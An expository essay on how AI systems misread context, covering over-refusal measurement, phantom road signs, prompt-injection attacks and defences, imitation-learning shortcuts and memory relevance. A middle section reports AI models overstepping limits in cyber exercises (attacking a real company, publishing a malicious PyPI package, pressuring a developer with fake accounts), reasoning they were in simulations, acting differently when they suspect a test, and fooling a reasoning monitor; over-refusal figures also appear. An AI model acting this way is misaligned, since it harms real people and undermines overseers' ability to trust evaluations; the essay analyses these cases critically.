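Some of this is a choice about penalties rather than a misreading. A company that fears helping someone build a biological weapon may decide to turn away many students to stop one attacker, just as the car in the earlier example stays put although the lights probably belong to an ambulance. People can reasonably disagree with that choice. But no choice of penalties explains a result in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), which gave Claude Opus 5.5 a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. In one task, a safety filter refused 89 per cent of the calls when the gamble came first and 1 per cent when the certain outcome came first. The situation was the same in both orders,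 so the filter must have been reacting to the wording.

### Missed danger and needless caution

An assistant that estimates how dangerous a request is needs a threshold above which it refuses to help. If a developer lowers the threshold, the assistant refuses more dangerous requests, but also more harmless ones that look slightly suspicious. Reducing both kinds of error requires estimates that better separate dangerous requests from harmless ones. If a test contains only dangerous requests, a higher score could come from either better estimates or a lower threshold.

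Tests that pair each case with its opposite can do this. Li and colleagues' definition of selectivity works just as well for the chat half of MSSBench if a warning or refusal counts as the cautious response. The table applies it to both.

| Test | Model | Cautious when needed | Cautious when not needed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSSBench chat | LLaVA 1.6 | 1.7% | 0.9% | 0.8 |
| MSSBench chat | GPT-4o | 19.8% | 1.2% | 18.6 |
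| MSSBench chat | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.5% | 5.2% | 38.3 |
| CORE-100 | GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 |
| CORE-100 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 |
| CORE-100 | Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | 86.7 |

The two tests differ too much for their scores to be compared, but within each test the last column distinguishes judgement from mere caution. LLaVA 1.6, one of the open-source models, almost never warned anyone, so its near-perfect record on safe scenes is not evidence of good judgement.

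Several apparent remedies score badly on this measure. Li and colleagues gave four models three kinds of instruction: to think step by step, to list the conditions for reaching the goal, and to break the goal into parts. Of the 12 combinations of model and instruction, only one produced a statistically reliable improvement in selectivity, of 0.04. A fourth instruction was to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable. It left DeepSeek R1's accuracy almost unchanged where the requirement applied, but the model chose the cautious option 31 percentage points more often where it didn't.

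A combined score can hide this too. On an earlier benchmark from the same team, instructing Llama 4 Scout to list conditions raised the share of prompts it answered correctly every time from 51.2 to 57.8 per cent. The improvement came from prompts without a hidden requirement. On prompts with one, which the instruction was meant to help with, the share fell from 66.9 to 57.0 per cent.

Safe and unsafe test cases need to be matched. *Can't See the Forest for the Trees* (2025) describes a benchmark with one set of unsafe combinations of image and text and another set for detecting over-caution. Separate sets reveal a model that refuses everything. But if the unsafe cases also differ from the safe ones in subject or wording, a model could score well on both sets by learning those differences, without working out what makes a combination dangerous. The cases in a matched pair differ only in the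 fact that changes the answer, so a model has to use that fact to tell them apart.

Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers to CORE-100 using notes that described the hidden requirement. GPT-5.4 enforced the requirement even in the versions where it had been removed, and so marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. When they gave GPT-5.4 only the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, it made no errors in 480 gradings.

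## Whether a sign, a text or a website is what it appears to be

What an observation means can depend on who or what produced it and how it reached the system. Drivers don't have to stop for a stop sign printed on a billboard. An instruction in an email doesn't carry the authority of the user who asked an assistant to summarize that email. A web page that appears to belong to a police force may be real, or it may be a mock-up that engineers built for a test. These are all cases of perceptual aliasing, and examining the sign, the instruction or the page more closely may not help, because a copy can match the original in every detail.

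### Pictures of signs and people

In 2021 a driver filmed the display of a Tesla that was following a truck loaded with traffic lights. The display showed one traffic light after another in the road ahead. The software had recognised the objects correctly, but they were not controlling a junction. Their movement was a clue, because working traffic lights stay in place and these moved along with the traffic. A map showing no junction at that point would have been another clue.

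Driver-assistance systems have also reacted to images of objects as if they were real. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, tested the Autopilot system of a Tesla Model X and a Mobileye 630, a device that warns the driver of hazards. When they inserted a stop sign into the advertisement on a digital billboard for less than half a second, the Tesla stopped in the road. It also braked for a picture of a pedestrian projected onto the road. The Mobileye device issued false alerts.

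A human driver would dismiss a stop sign in the middle of an advertisement, because road authorities don't put them there. The two systems apparently relied on what the object looked like. Requiring a second sensor to confirm every object would stop a car from reacting to the projected pedestrian, which has no body to reflect radar. But radar sometimes misses real pedestrians, so the same requirement could cause a car to hit someone, which is far worse than braking for a picture.

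Nassi and colleagues proposed a defence that uses only the camera. Four small neural networks check whether the object's brightness is plausible, whether its surface looks like a sign's, whether it has depth and whether it belongs where it is. The last network receives only the surroundings, with the sign blanked out. Together they caught 99.4 per cent of the phantom signs without rejecting a real one. The team made or collected the test images itself, so that figure may not hold for other roads and projectors.

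Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, report that commercial sign-recognition systems commonly remember a sign's location once they have recognised it. This makes it harder to hide a real sign, because the car needs to recognise it only once while driving past. A false sign may likewise need to fool the software only once.

In March 2025 Mark Rober, an engineer who makes YouTube videos, set up a wall across a road and covered it with a picture of the road behind it. A Tesla on Autopilot, which relied on cameras, drove through the wall, while a car with a laser sensor stopped. Critics objected that Rober had not used Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving software. Another YouTube creator then repeated the test with that software, and an older Tesla failed to stop but a newer one stopped. These were single demonstrations,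 but the laser sensor's advantage is easy to explain, because it measures the distance to the wall regardless of the picture on it.

A real metal stop sign on the back of a lorry has the right shape, surface and depth, so measuring distance doesn't help. Like the stacked cones mentioned earlier, the sign is a genuine traffic device that isn't in use. The car has to work that out from the sign's position and movement, or from a map.

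### Text that gives orders

An assistant that reads web pages, emails or documents has a similar problem with text. In prompt injection, someone plants text in material that a model will process so that the model treats the text as an instruction. Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form in 2023, in which the attacker leaves the text where the assistant is likely to find it, without interacting with the assistant directly.

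The attack works because a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of the web page as one sequence of text. Labels mark the parts, and developers train models to give each part different authority, but nothing in the model's design enforces the difference. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, contrasts this with a similar weakness in databases, which programmers fixed by passing commands and data separately. Language models have no equivalent separation, and the centre warns that there may never be a complete fix.

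Evtimov and colleagues (2025) tested browsing agents with a benchmark called *WASP*. The agents began to follow planted instructions in 16 to 86 per cent of cases, depending on the model and setup, but completed the attacker's whole task in at most 17 per cent. Often they were not capable enough to finish, and this protection will not last as agents improve.

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that planted instructions succeeded against its browser agent in 23.6 per cent of test cases without special defences and 11.2 per cent with them. By November it had reduced this to about 1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, against an attacker that made repeated attempts. Still, if each malicious page independently had a 1 per cent chance of success, an agent that read 100 of them would have a 63 per cent chance of obeying at least one.

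Low attack success rates also depend on who is attacking. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues designed attacks to suit each of 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

A different approach uses ordinary software, outside the model, to track where information came from. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system in which one model plans the job from the user's request alone and never reads the web page. A second model reads the page but has no tools. The software records the source of each piece of information and checks it against a set of rules before any tool uses it. The system completed 77 per cent of the tasks in a standard benchmark with a guarantee against a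 defined class of attacks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. It is better suited to a request such as "pay this invoice", where the document only supplies an amount and an account, than to one such as "do what my manager's email asks", where the agent is supposed to take its instructions from the email.

A vision-language model that drives has to follow some of the text it sees, because road signs give instructions. In *CHAI*, Burbano and colleagues (2025) placed signs with misleading words in view of models that control vehicles and drones. The attack succeeded in 81.8 per cent of cases against DriveLM, a research system for driving. In one scene, the sign led the system to choose a left turn although people were using the crosswalk. DriveLM is not a robotaxi, and a production car has other software that could veto such a turn. But a car cannot protect itself by ignoring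 every instruction written on a sign, because it would then miss roadworks signs. It has to judge whether somebody with authority over the road put the sign there, and a home-made sign can look much like an official one.

### Exercises on the live internet

Developers often test agents on mock websites, where submitting a form or deleting a record affects nobody. A good mock-up looks like a live site, so an agent can mistake one for the other. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude models taking unintended actions on real sites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal impact on the world.

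According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page described an unsolved homicide and had a tip form. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. The model sent the Philadelphia police a tip about a person "matching the description", although the website gave no description. The tip, dated 18 July, went to spam and never reached an investigator.

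The tip's wording doesn't show whether the model recognized the form as live, because it could have written the same words on a mock-up. Its job was to perform "example tasks", which sounds like practice, and practice text would be harmless on a practice site. But the model could also have recognized the site as real, read its list of prohibitions too literally, and found none against using a form.

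Four more serious incidents, all in cybersecurity exercises, offer better evidence of how models interpreted their surroundings. According to a September 2026 assessment by Anthropic, the model in each exercise had to retrieve a secret piece of data from a fictional target. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

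Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real, but because the company was reachable and the name matched, the model wrongly assumed that it was part of the exercise and that attacking it was permitted. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the exercise with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

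An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real. Most of the evidence suggested that it was real, but the model concluded that it was working on a replica of the entire internet. When it later recognised the mistake, it stopped its attack immediately. Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the same record, and in most runs it continued attacking, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

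Claude Mythos 5, the model whose behaviour most concerned Anthropic, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Fortune (2026) reports that the model cited not recognising the certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for a website's identity, as one sign that it was in a simulation. This is weak evidence, because an organisation missing from a model's training data may just be new or obscure.

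In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to have attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation as too strong, because it had relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Anthropic now describes the models' reasoning as biased. When it showed the results of Mythos 5's commands one at a time to fresh copies of the model, without the history of the exercise, the copies were much more likely to interpret the results as coming from a real system.

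That experiment alone could reflect an honest misreading. According to the prompt, there was no internet, and a system that is nearly certain of something should need strong evidence to conclude otherwise. A better test is to correct the account and see whether the action changes. Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the environment was real. Mythos 5 then acknowledged possible harm more often, but its behaviour did not change meaningfully until the evidence was unambiguous. In several places it had also noted that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated.

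So a mistaken belief explains Opus 4.7's attack fairly well but Mythos 5's rather poorly. The harm a wrong guess would cause matters as much as its probability. In the flashing-lights example, a 15 per cent chance of a school bus was enough to keep the car where it was. By the same reasoning, even a modest chance that strangers would install the package should have stopped Mythos 5, no matter how likely it thought it was to be in a simulation.

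The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, had its own incident with Mythos 5 in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that the model's actions went beyond the intended scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI had turned on internet access deliberately, so no setup error was involved this time. In one run, the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

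Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the exercise in simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies had similar but less prominent results.

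Such reasoning can also mislead monitors. Anthropic tested an automatic monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event, and found that it would have missed the PyPI incident because it accepted the claim that the environment was simulated and so found no real harm.

### Suspecting a test

A model can also suspect, rightly or wrongly, that it is being tested. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) call a model situationally aware if it knows it is a model and can recognise whether it is being tested or in use. This is much narrower than Endsley's situation awareness. Berglund and colleagues warned that a model with this ability could pass a safety test and act differently afterwards, without anyone noticing that the test had failed. At the time, they thought GPT-3-level models had at best a weak form of this ability.

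Three years later, the suspicion is routine in some tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, describes pre-release testing of recent models. In 96 per cent of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

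The model was in a test every time, so the 96 per cent is not an error rate. Measuring how well it can tell tests from real use also requires knowing how often it considers the possibility of a test in ordinary conversations. If that rate were also 96 per cent, the model would not be distinguishing the two. The cautious answers in CORE-100 need the same kind of comparison.

Real sessions vastly outnumber tests, so even a low rate of false suspicion can produce more false suspicions than correct ones. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time. Suppose a model also identified 80 per cent of tests, wrongly suspected a test in 5 per cent of real sessions, and one session in every 1,000 was a test (the last two figures are invented). About 98 per cent of its suspicions would then be wrong. If it became less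 careful whenever it suspected a test, nearly everyone affected would be a real user. Someone who had lost a job and asked about tall bridges might get a reply written for a benchmark, because the question resembles a benchmark question.

For testers, the bigger problem is a model that correctly suspects it is being tested. They want to know how the model behaves in use, but may instead be measuring how it behaves when it thinks it is being graded. They can't reliably tell from the model's output, because Opus 4.6 disclosed its awareness of being tested in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent for its predecessor. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators therefore need access to a model's internal workings.

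Anthropic already uses such access. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, internal evidence linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema (2026), who examines these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

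A model that believes it is being tested may behave better or worse. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it. In the cybersecurity exercises, belief in a simulation went along with more harm. Both findings can be true, because "this is a test" combines the claim that somebody is watching, which favours good behaviour, with the claim that nobody can get hurt, which removes a reason for restraint. A model that accepted the first claim would seem safer in a test than it is, while one that accepted the second could seem more dangerous than it is.

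This makes the results for newer models hard to interpret. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were more aware of being tested. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right, because either would lower the rate of harm in a test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The PyPI incident strongly supports this recommendation, because the model gave the same excuse while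 acting on the live internet.

In its published principles for Claude, Anthropic allows the model to point out that it may be in a test, but asks it to "behave as if the consequences may be real". This guidance mostly passes Heng's test, since an action that is acceptable in the real world is usually acceptable in a simulation of it. Cybersecurity exercises are an exception, because a model that treats an isolated exercise as live may refuse to attack, and its developer may then underestimate what it can do. A prompt that limits the model's attacks to listed addresses would remove most of this conflict, because the same limits would apply whether or not the network was real. Giving only a company name would not be enough, as Opus 4.7's choice of target showed.

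## When context causes the misreading

In Anthropic's follow-up to the cybersecurity exercises, fresh copies of Mythos 5 were more likely than the original to recognise a real system, although they had seen less of the exercise. Extra information can't raise an ideal reasoner's expected loss, because the reasoner can always ignore it, just as the car with a clock could have continued to stay put at night. But this assumes that the reasoner has the right probabilities. A learned system has to work out from its training data which parts of its input matter, and every extra input may contain a shortcut, a cue that predicted the right answer in training but isn't what makes that answer right.

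### Animals and their backgrounds

Cows in photographs usually stand on grass. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave a commercial image-recognition service a picture of a cow in a pasture, and it returned the label "cow" with 99 per cent confidence. When they gave it a picture of a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water and seashore but no animal.

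The researchers measured the effect using camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take pictures when an animal sets them off. They trained a network on pictures from ten sites in the American Southwest, then tested it on new pictures from those sites and from nine others in the same region. It misidentified the animal in 19 per cent of pictures from the familiar sites and 41 per cent from the new ones. Each site had its own mix of species, so a network that recognised a particular bush could use it to predict which animal was likely to be nearby.

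When Beery and colleagues cropped the pictures to the animal, the error rate fell to 8 per cent at familiar sites and 20 per cent at new ones. Some of that gain may have nothing to do with shortcuts, because cropping also makes the animal larger in the network's input. The error rate was still more than twice as high at new sites, so the background can't be the whole explanation. Lighting and camera angle also vary between sites, and cropping doesn't remove those differences.

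Taking the background into account is reasonable. Cows are rarer on beaches, so a system should start with a lower probability of seeing one there, but a clear view of a cow should easily outweigh that.

### The brake light

A shortcut does more harm when the system's own actions control the cue. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) explain this in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* with a car that learns by imitation. Engineers record what a human driver sees and does, then train a network to produce the same actions from the same images. Suppose the images include a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes.

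1. The driver sees a pedestrian and brakes, and the light comes on immediately.
2. In the recordings, the light is therefore on in almost every frame where the driver is braking, and off in almost every other frame.
3. The network learns to brake when the light is on. This is easier than recognising pedestrians, and it works well even on recordings that the engineers kept back for testing, because a human was driving in those too.
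4. On the road, the network controls the brake. A pedestrian steps out, but the light is off because nothing has braked yet. The network doesn't brake, so the light stays off.

A network trained on the same images with the dashboard hidden has to use the pedestrian instead, so it drives better with less information.

The test recordings don't reveal the problem because the network gets so few frames wrong. In a hypothetical three-second stop filmed at ten frames a second, a network that copies the light gets 29 of the 30 braking frames right. It misses only the first, which is the frame in which the driver decided to brake.

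The brake light is a hypothetical example. De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games by adding the player's previous action to the input. In the games, it appeared as a small number on the screen. These policies predicted the expert's recorded actions almost perfectly, but when they had to play on their own, they needed many more demonstrations than policies without the extra input, or failed altogether. In Pong, adding the number improved the policy's predictions of the expert's moves but made it play worse.

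### Copying the previous action

A history of recent frames can mislead a driving policy in the same way as the brake light, because a driver who is braking now was usually braking a tenth of a second ago. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and co-workers in the video game Grand Theft Auto V that compared driving policies with and without access to the car's past positions. The policy with the history predicted the expert's recorded driving better. But when it drove, it covered little more than half the distance the other policy did and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other, though the results varied widely.

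Researchers call this the copycat problem, a name that goes back to *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020). *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) identified a related fault, the inertia problem, in simulated driving. A car that is stopped in one frame is nearly always stopped in the next, so a policy that receives the car's speed can learn that a stopped car stays stopped.

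Copying can also produce high scores. In an open-loop test, the software plans a path for a recorded scene and is scored on how close that path is to the one the human driver took. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) showed that a simple network could match the best planners of the time on such a test using only the car's own motion, with no view of the road. In a closed-loop test, the software drives in a simulator, where its actions affect what happens next.

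Large models have not solved the problem. The newest kind, the vision-language-action model, takes images and text and produces a planned path. He, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested one called Impromptu-VLA in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* The model receives a front-camera image and a written summary of the car's last three seconds of motion. Removing the image raised its average open-loop error only from 31 to 33 centimetres. In closed-loop tests, which used deliberately dangerous scenarios, removing the image lowered its safety score by 14.6 per cent, so the image was of some use. But the car crashed in 77 per cent of the scenarios with the image and 79 per cent without it. With random noise in place of the image, the car crashed in 74 per cent, though it also left the road more often.

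Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, found something similar in Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model from Nvidia. Removing the record of the car's recent motion changed the planned forward movement about ten times as much as blanking out the cameras. That comparison alone proves little, since any planner needs the car's speed. In a stronger test, they placed a stationary obstacle in the car's lane in a simulator. The planned path ran into the obstacle 58 per cent of the time, although a simple classifier could detect it almost perfectly from the model's internal representation and the model often mentioned it in its written reasoning.

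That result was open-loop, but the problem remained in closed-loop tests, where the model could react as it drove. In one test, a car ahead stopped in the lane. In the 24 scenes where only braking would avoid a collision, the model slowed down but still hit the car in 13. Its past speed had far too much influence, although the slowing shows that it did not just copy its last action. Steering depended much more on the cameras. All the hazards were simulated, because recordings of human driving contain hardly any cases of a car approaching a stationary obstacle at speed.

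Another way to detect copying is to keep the history the same and change the destination. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, did this with recordings from Waymo's cars. Their planner completed 51 per cent of drives to the original destinations. When they added new destinations, such as one that required a left turn where the human had gone straight on, it completed 21 per cent of the enlarged set. This test was partly unfair, because the planner always followed its most probable path, whatever the destination. When they let it choose the path that ended nearest the destination, it completed 31 per cent.

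*Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) found the opposite problem in recent robot policies, which often make too little use of their past actions. Training them to predict those past actions as well as future ones tripled the performance of policies with long histories. A policy with a history therefore doesn't inevitably copy its past actions, and a fix designed to suppress information about past actions could make such a robot perform worse.

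### Answers without a picture

The wording of a question can also provide a shortcut. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested 12 vision-language models on DriveBench, a benchmark with 19,200 images and 20,498 questions about road scenes. The questions cover what objects are doing, where they will go, what the car should do and how it will move. Each model answered with clear images, with images degraded in 15 ways, such as by fog, blur or a failed camera, and with a completely black image.

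Many models gave plausible answers about roads they could not see. The table shows their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about how an object was moving, where guessing would score about 33 per cent.

| Model | Clear image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, smaller version | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, larger version | 60.0% | 23.5% |
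| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

People scored 93.3 per cent with clear images and much lower with damaged ones, while most models' scores hardly changed. Without the black-image test, the models' steady scores would look like robustness to bad weather.

The models could guess because each question named a camera and gave the object's position in the image, and cars in a given position often move in the same way. The data behind the benchmark were also lopsided. Until Xie and colleagues rebalanced them, "going straight" was the answer to 78.6 per cent of questions about how the car itself would move.

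GPT-4o scored the same with and without images, so its 59 per cent is not evidence that it used them. The equal scores don't prove that it ignored them either, since it could have answered different questions correctly each time. The larger Qwen2-VL scored almost the same as GPT-4o with clear images but 36.5 points lower without them, so it must have been using them. As with the paired tests for assistants, the difference between the two conditions is more informative than either score alone.

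Open-ended answers were harder to judge. Another language model graded them, and GPT-4o's planning answers scored 75.8 out of 100 with images and 73.2 without. "Keep a safe distance" is sound advice on almost any road, so a grader that rewards sensible advice will give it credit even when the model received no images.

When Xie and colleagues mentioned the damage in the question, most models' accuracy fell, partly because some began to reply that they couldn't tell. The scoring could therefore penalise an honest reply, even though it is much better than a lucky guess when a car's camera has failed.

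These models date from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones still have trouble telling what matters in a scene. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) separates things that affect the car now, such as a green light, from things that soon might, such as a pedestrian at the kerb, and things that don't, such as a parked van off to one side. The best of 13 models answered 70.6 per cent of the questions correctly, and four scored below the 46 per cent or so expected from guessing. Models that answered well were no more likely to plan good paths.

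### Irrelevant text, long conversations and memories

An assistant's context window often contains text that is irrelevant to the request. Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) added such text to school arithmetic problems. In one, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of the kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. Additions like this reduced accuracy by up to 65 per cent. A likely reason is that nearly every number in a school problem belongs in the calculation, so using all of them usually works.

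Long conversations bring a problem much like the copycat's, because the model's own earlier replies become part of its input. Laban and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and gave them to 15 models over several turns. Performance fell by an average of 39 per cent. When the models received the same pieces in a single message, they kept about 95 per cent of their original performance, so most of the loss came from spreading the instructions over several turns. The models tended to guess the missing details early and keep building on those guesses after the user supplied the real ones. Newer models may do better, but the experiment with copies of Mythos 5 suggests that a model's own history could still mislead it in 2026.

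Stored memories can cause the same problem in later conversations. The software typically looks for notes that resemble the user's message and places them in the context window. Similar notes are often irrelevant, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a prompt for the assistant with the warning that "most retrieved episodes will be off-topic". If a user with diabetes asks for a cake recipe for a colleague's birthday, a note about the diabetes will look relevant, and the assistant may give a sugar-free recipe.

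*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) sorts memories by how they should affect a request. A liking for Sichuan food should not affect an answer about the weather, but it may affect a dinner order. Being vegetarian should always affect a dinner order. The same memory can therefore be irrelevant to one request and decisive in another, so deleting memories in advance can't solve the problem.

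Instructions can make an assistant use its memory less. One set in *PersistBench* (2026) tells it to ignore all memories unless it strictly needs them, and never to bring up health, relationships or money from memory. This should prevent many intrusive replies. But if the user who asks about tall bridges had mentioned losing their job in a conversation a week earlier, rather than in the same message, an assistant following these instructions might treat the question as one about tourism. A general rule against using memory reduces one kind of error but makes another more likely, as does a lower threshold for refusing requests.

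*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) instead groups notes under headings such as health and finance to help the assistant judge which memories matter. The headings could help keep a medical note out of a tax question, but they wouldn't help with the cake, where the health note seems to belong.

### Breaking a shortcut

One way to test whether a cue causes an action is to change the cue. If engineers switched the brake light on and off at random, the human driver's braking wouldn't change, showing that the light doesn't cause it. De Haan and colleagues trained a single network to act on any subset of its inputs, then searched for the best subset by having the network attempt the tasks. In the two control tasks, it performed almost as well as a policy without the confusing input after a few dozen attempts, and in two of the three Atari games it matched one.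 Asking an expert what to do in selected states worked for the control tasks but not for Atari.

The method needs inputs that separate neatly into parts, such as "pedestrian" and "light", and camera images don't. The search also has to try policies that ignore the pedestrian before rejecting them, so for a car it would have to run in a simulator.

Adding rewards for good driving can also weaken the habit of copying, but the rewards have to cover everything that matters. When Zhou, Shi and Li combined imitation with reinforcement learning, their planner completed 50 per cent of the drives with changed destinations, up from 31 per cent. But it also hit things or left the road in 49 per cent, up from about 25 per cent, while the old planner had often got stuck, which is usually safer.

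Another approach is to train on counterfactual pairs, which show the same scene with different decisions. *Commit2Drive* (2026) describes how to make them from recorded drives. Software keeps the path a driver followed but changes the speed along it to match each of the other possible decisions, such as braking or accelerating. It also marks which decisions are acceptable, forbidding acceleration just before a red light, for example. The model then can't work out the path from the scene alone and has to follow the decision. However, such examples can't replace ordinary driving data. In *Counterfactual VLA* (2025), a model trained without its large set of ordinary drives quickly overfitted, learning its examples too closely to cope with new ones.

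Similar pairs can expose a shortcut in a trained model. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) describes robots given a new instruction in a familiar scene. One model, OpenVLA-OFT, carried out the new instruction in 0.4 per cent of cases and the old task from its training in 78.6 per cent. A correction compares the action the robot would choose from the scene alone with the action it chooses after reading the instruction, then exaggerates the difference. This made another model less likely to repeat the old task, but that model still succeeded in only 10.3 per cent of attempts at the harder, unfamiliar tasks.

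Alpamayo-1.5 could evidently already plan a safe stop, since Cercola and colleagues corrected its paths without retraining it. While the model was generating a path, their software steered it away from any that went too far forward to stop before the obstacle. With the obstacle's exact position supplied, the share of paths that hit it fell from 58.1 to 14.5 per cent, and collisions in the 24 braking scenes fell from 13 to none.

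A real car doesn't receive exact positions, so they also estimated the obstacle's position from the model's internal representation. At simulated sites that were new to the estimator, this reduced the share from 65.0 to 11.7 per cent. But the estimator failed in a second simulator with different graphics. Even after retraining there, it had trouble distinguishing a stopped car from a moving one, which is necessary for deciding whether to brake.

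*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reviews the known cases and concludes that each has needed its own fix, and that nobody has shown any of these fixes to work on another case. The exception is to keep asking an expert what to do in the situations that the policy's own actions lead to. This method is general but expensive.

### Choosing what to keep

A policy can also receive less history. *BPP* (Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues that long histories cause trouble because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so training covers a shrinking share of them. For example, a robot that has to put two spoonfuls of sugar in a coffee may miss several times. No skilled demonstrator misses in quite the same way, so the robot's history soon looks like nothing in its training data, even though the cup still needs the same amount of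 sugar.

Teaching the policy what to look for in the history didn't solve this. In a task that involved entering a password by pressing buttons, Mark and colleagues also trained the policy to report how many buttons it had pressed, which it needed to remember. It got better at reporting the count on the expert's recordings but much worse on its own attempts, and its success rate fell from 56 to 19 per cent. Training it to predict longer sequences of actions helped but left a large gap.

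Their solution is to keep only a few key moments, such as each press of a button or each spoonful that reaches the cup. A vision-language model picks these out, and the policy never receives the fumbles in between. On real robots, the success rate was 70 per cent higher than with the best alternative they tried.

Driving software can benefit from a shorter memory too. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Not All History Helps*, built a planner that uses its previous plan but can give that plan less weight when it no longer fits, for example because the car has begun to brake. Remembering one earlier plan led to fewer collisions than remembering two or four. The complete system's average collision rate was 23.3 per cent lower than the best earlier result on the same test, though part of that improvement came from other changes in training.

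Choosing what to keep requires knowing what will matter. Mark and colleagues wrote a short description of the key moments for each task, which is easy when the task involves a password or a cup of coffee. On a public road, the key moment might be an officer raising a hand just before a lorry blocks the view, and a planner that kept only its last plan could lose it.

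## Getting context from maps, rules, messages and people

Even if a car remembers every frame it has recorded, it may still need facts that its cameras can't capture, such as the school calendar, the law on crossing a solid line or a power cut on the other side of town. Designers can store some of these facts in advance, arrange for other people to send them, or let the system ask for them.

### Maps and written rules

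A map stores information that a car would otherwise have to work out on every visit, such as which traffic light controls which lane. When a Waymo car came upon a school bus loading students in Austin, a map could have shown whether the road had a divider, and so whether oncoming cars had to stop. But a map shows a road as it was when last surveyed, so it is least reliable at roadworks, where crews have just changed the layout.

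*Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues, 2022) surveys ways of combining learned models with what people already know, such as the laws of physics and how road users commonly behave. Some methods build this knowledge into training, while others check a model's output against it. The knowledge can be written down as an ontology, a formal list of kinds of things and the relations among them. Software could use an ontology to infer that a parked van is an obstacle blocking the lane, and that overtaking is therefore an option.

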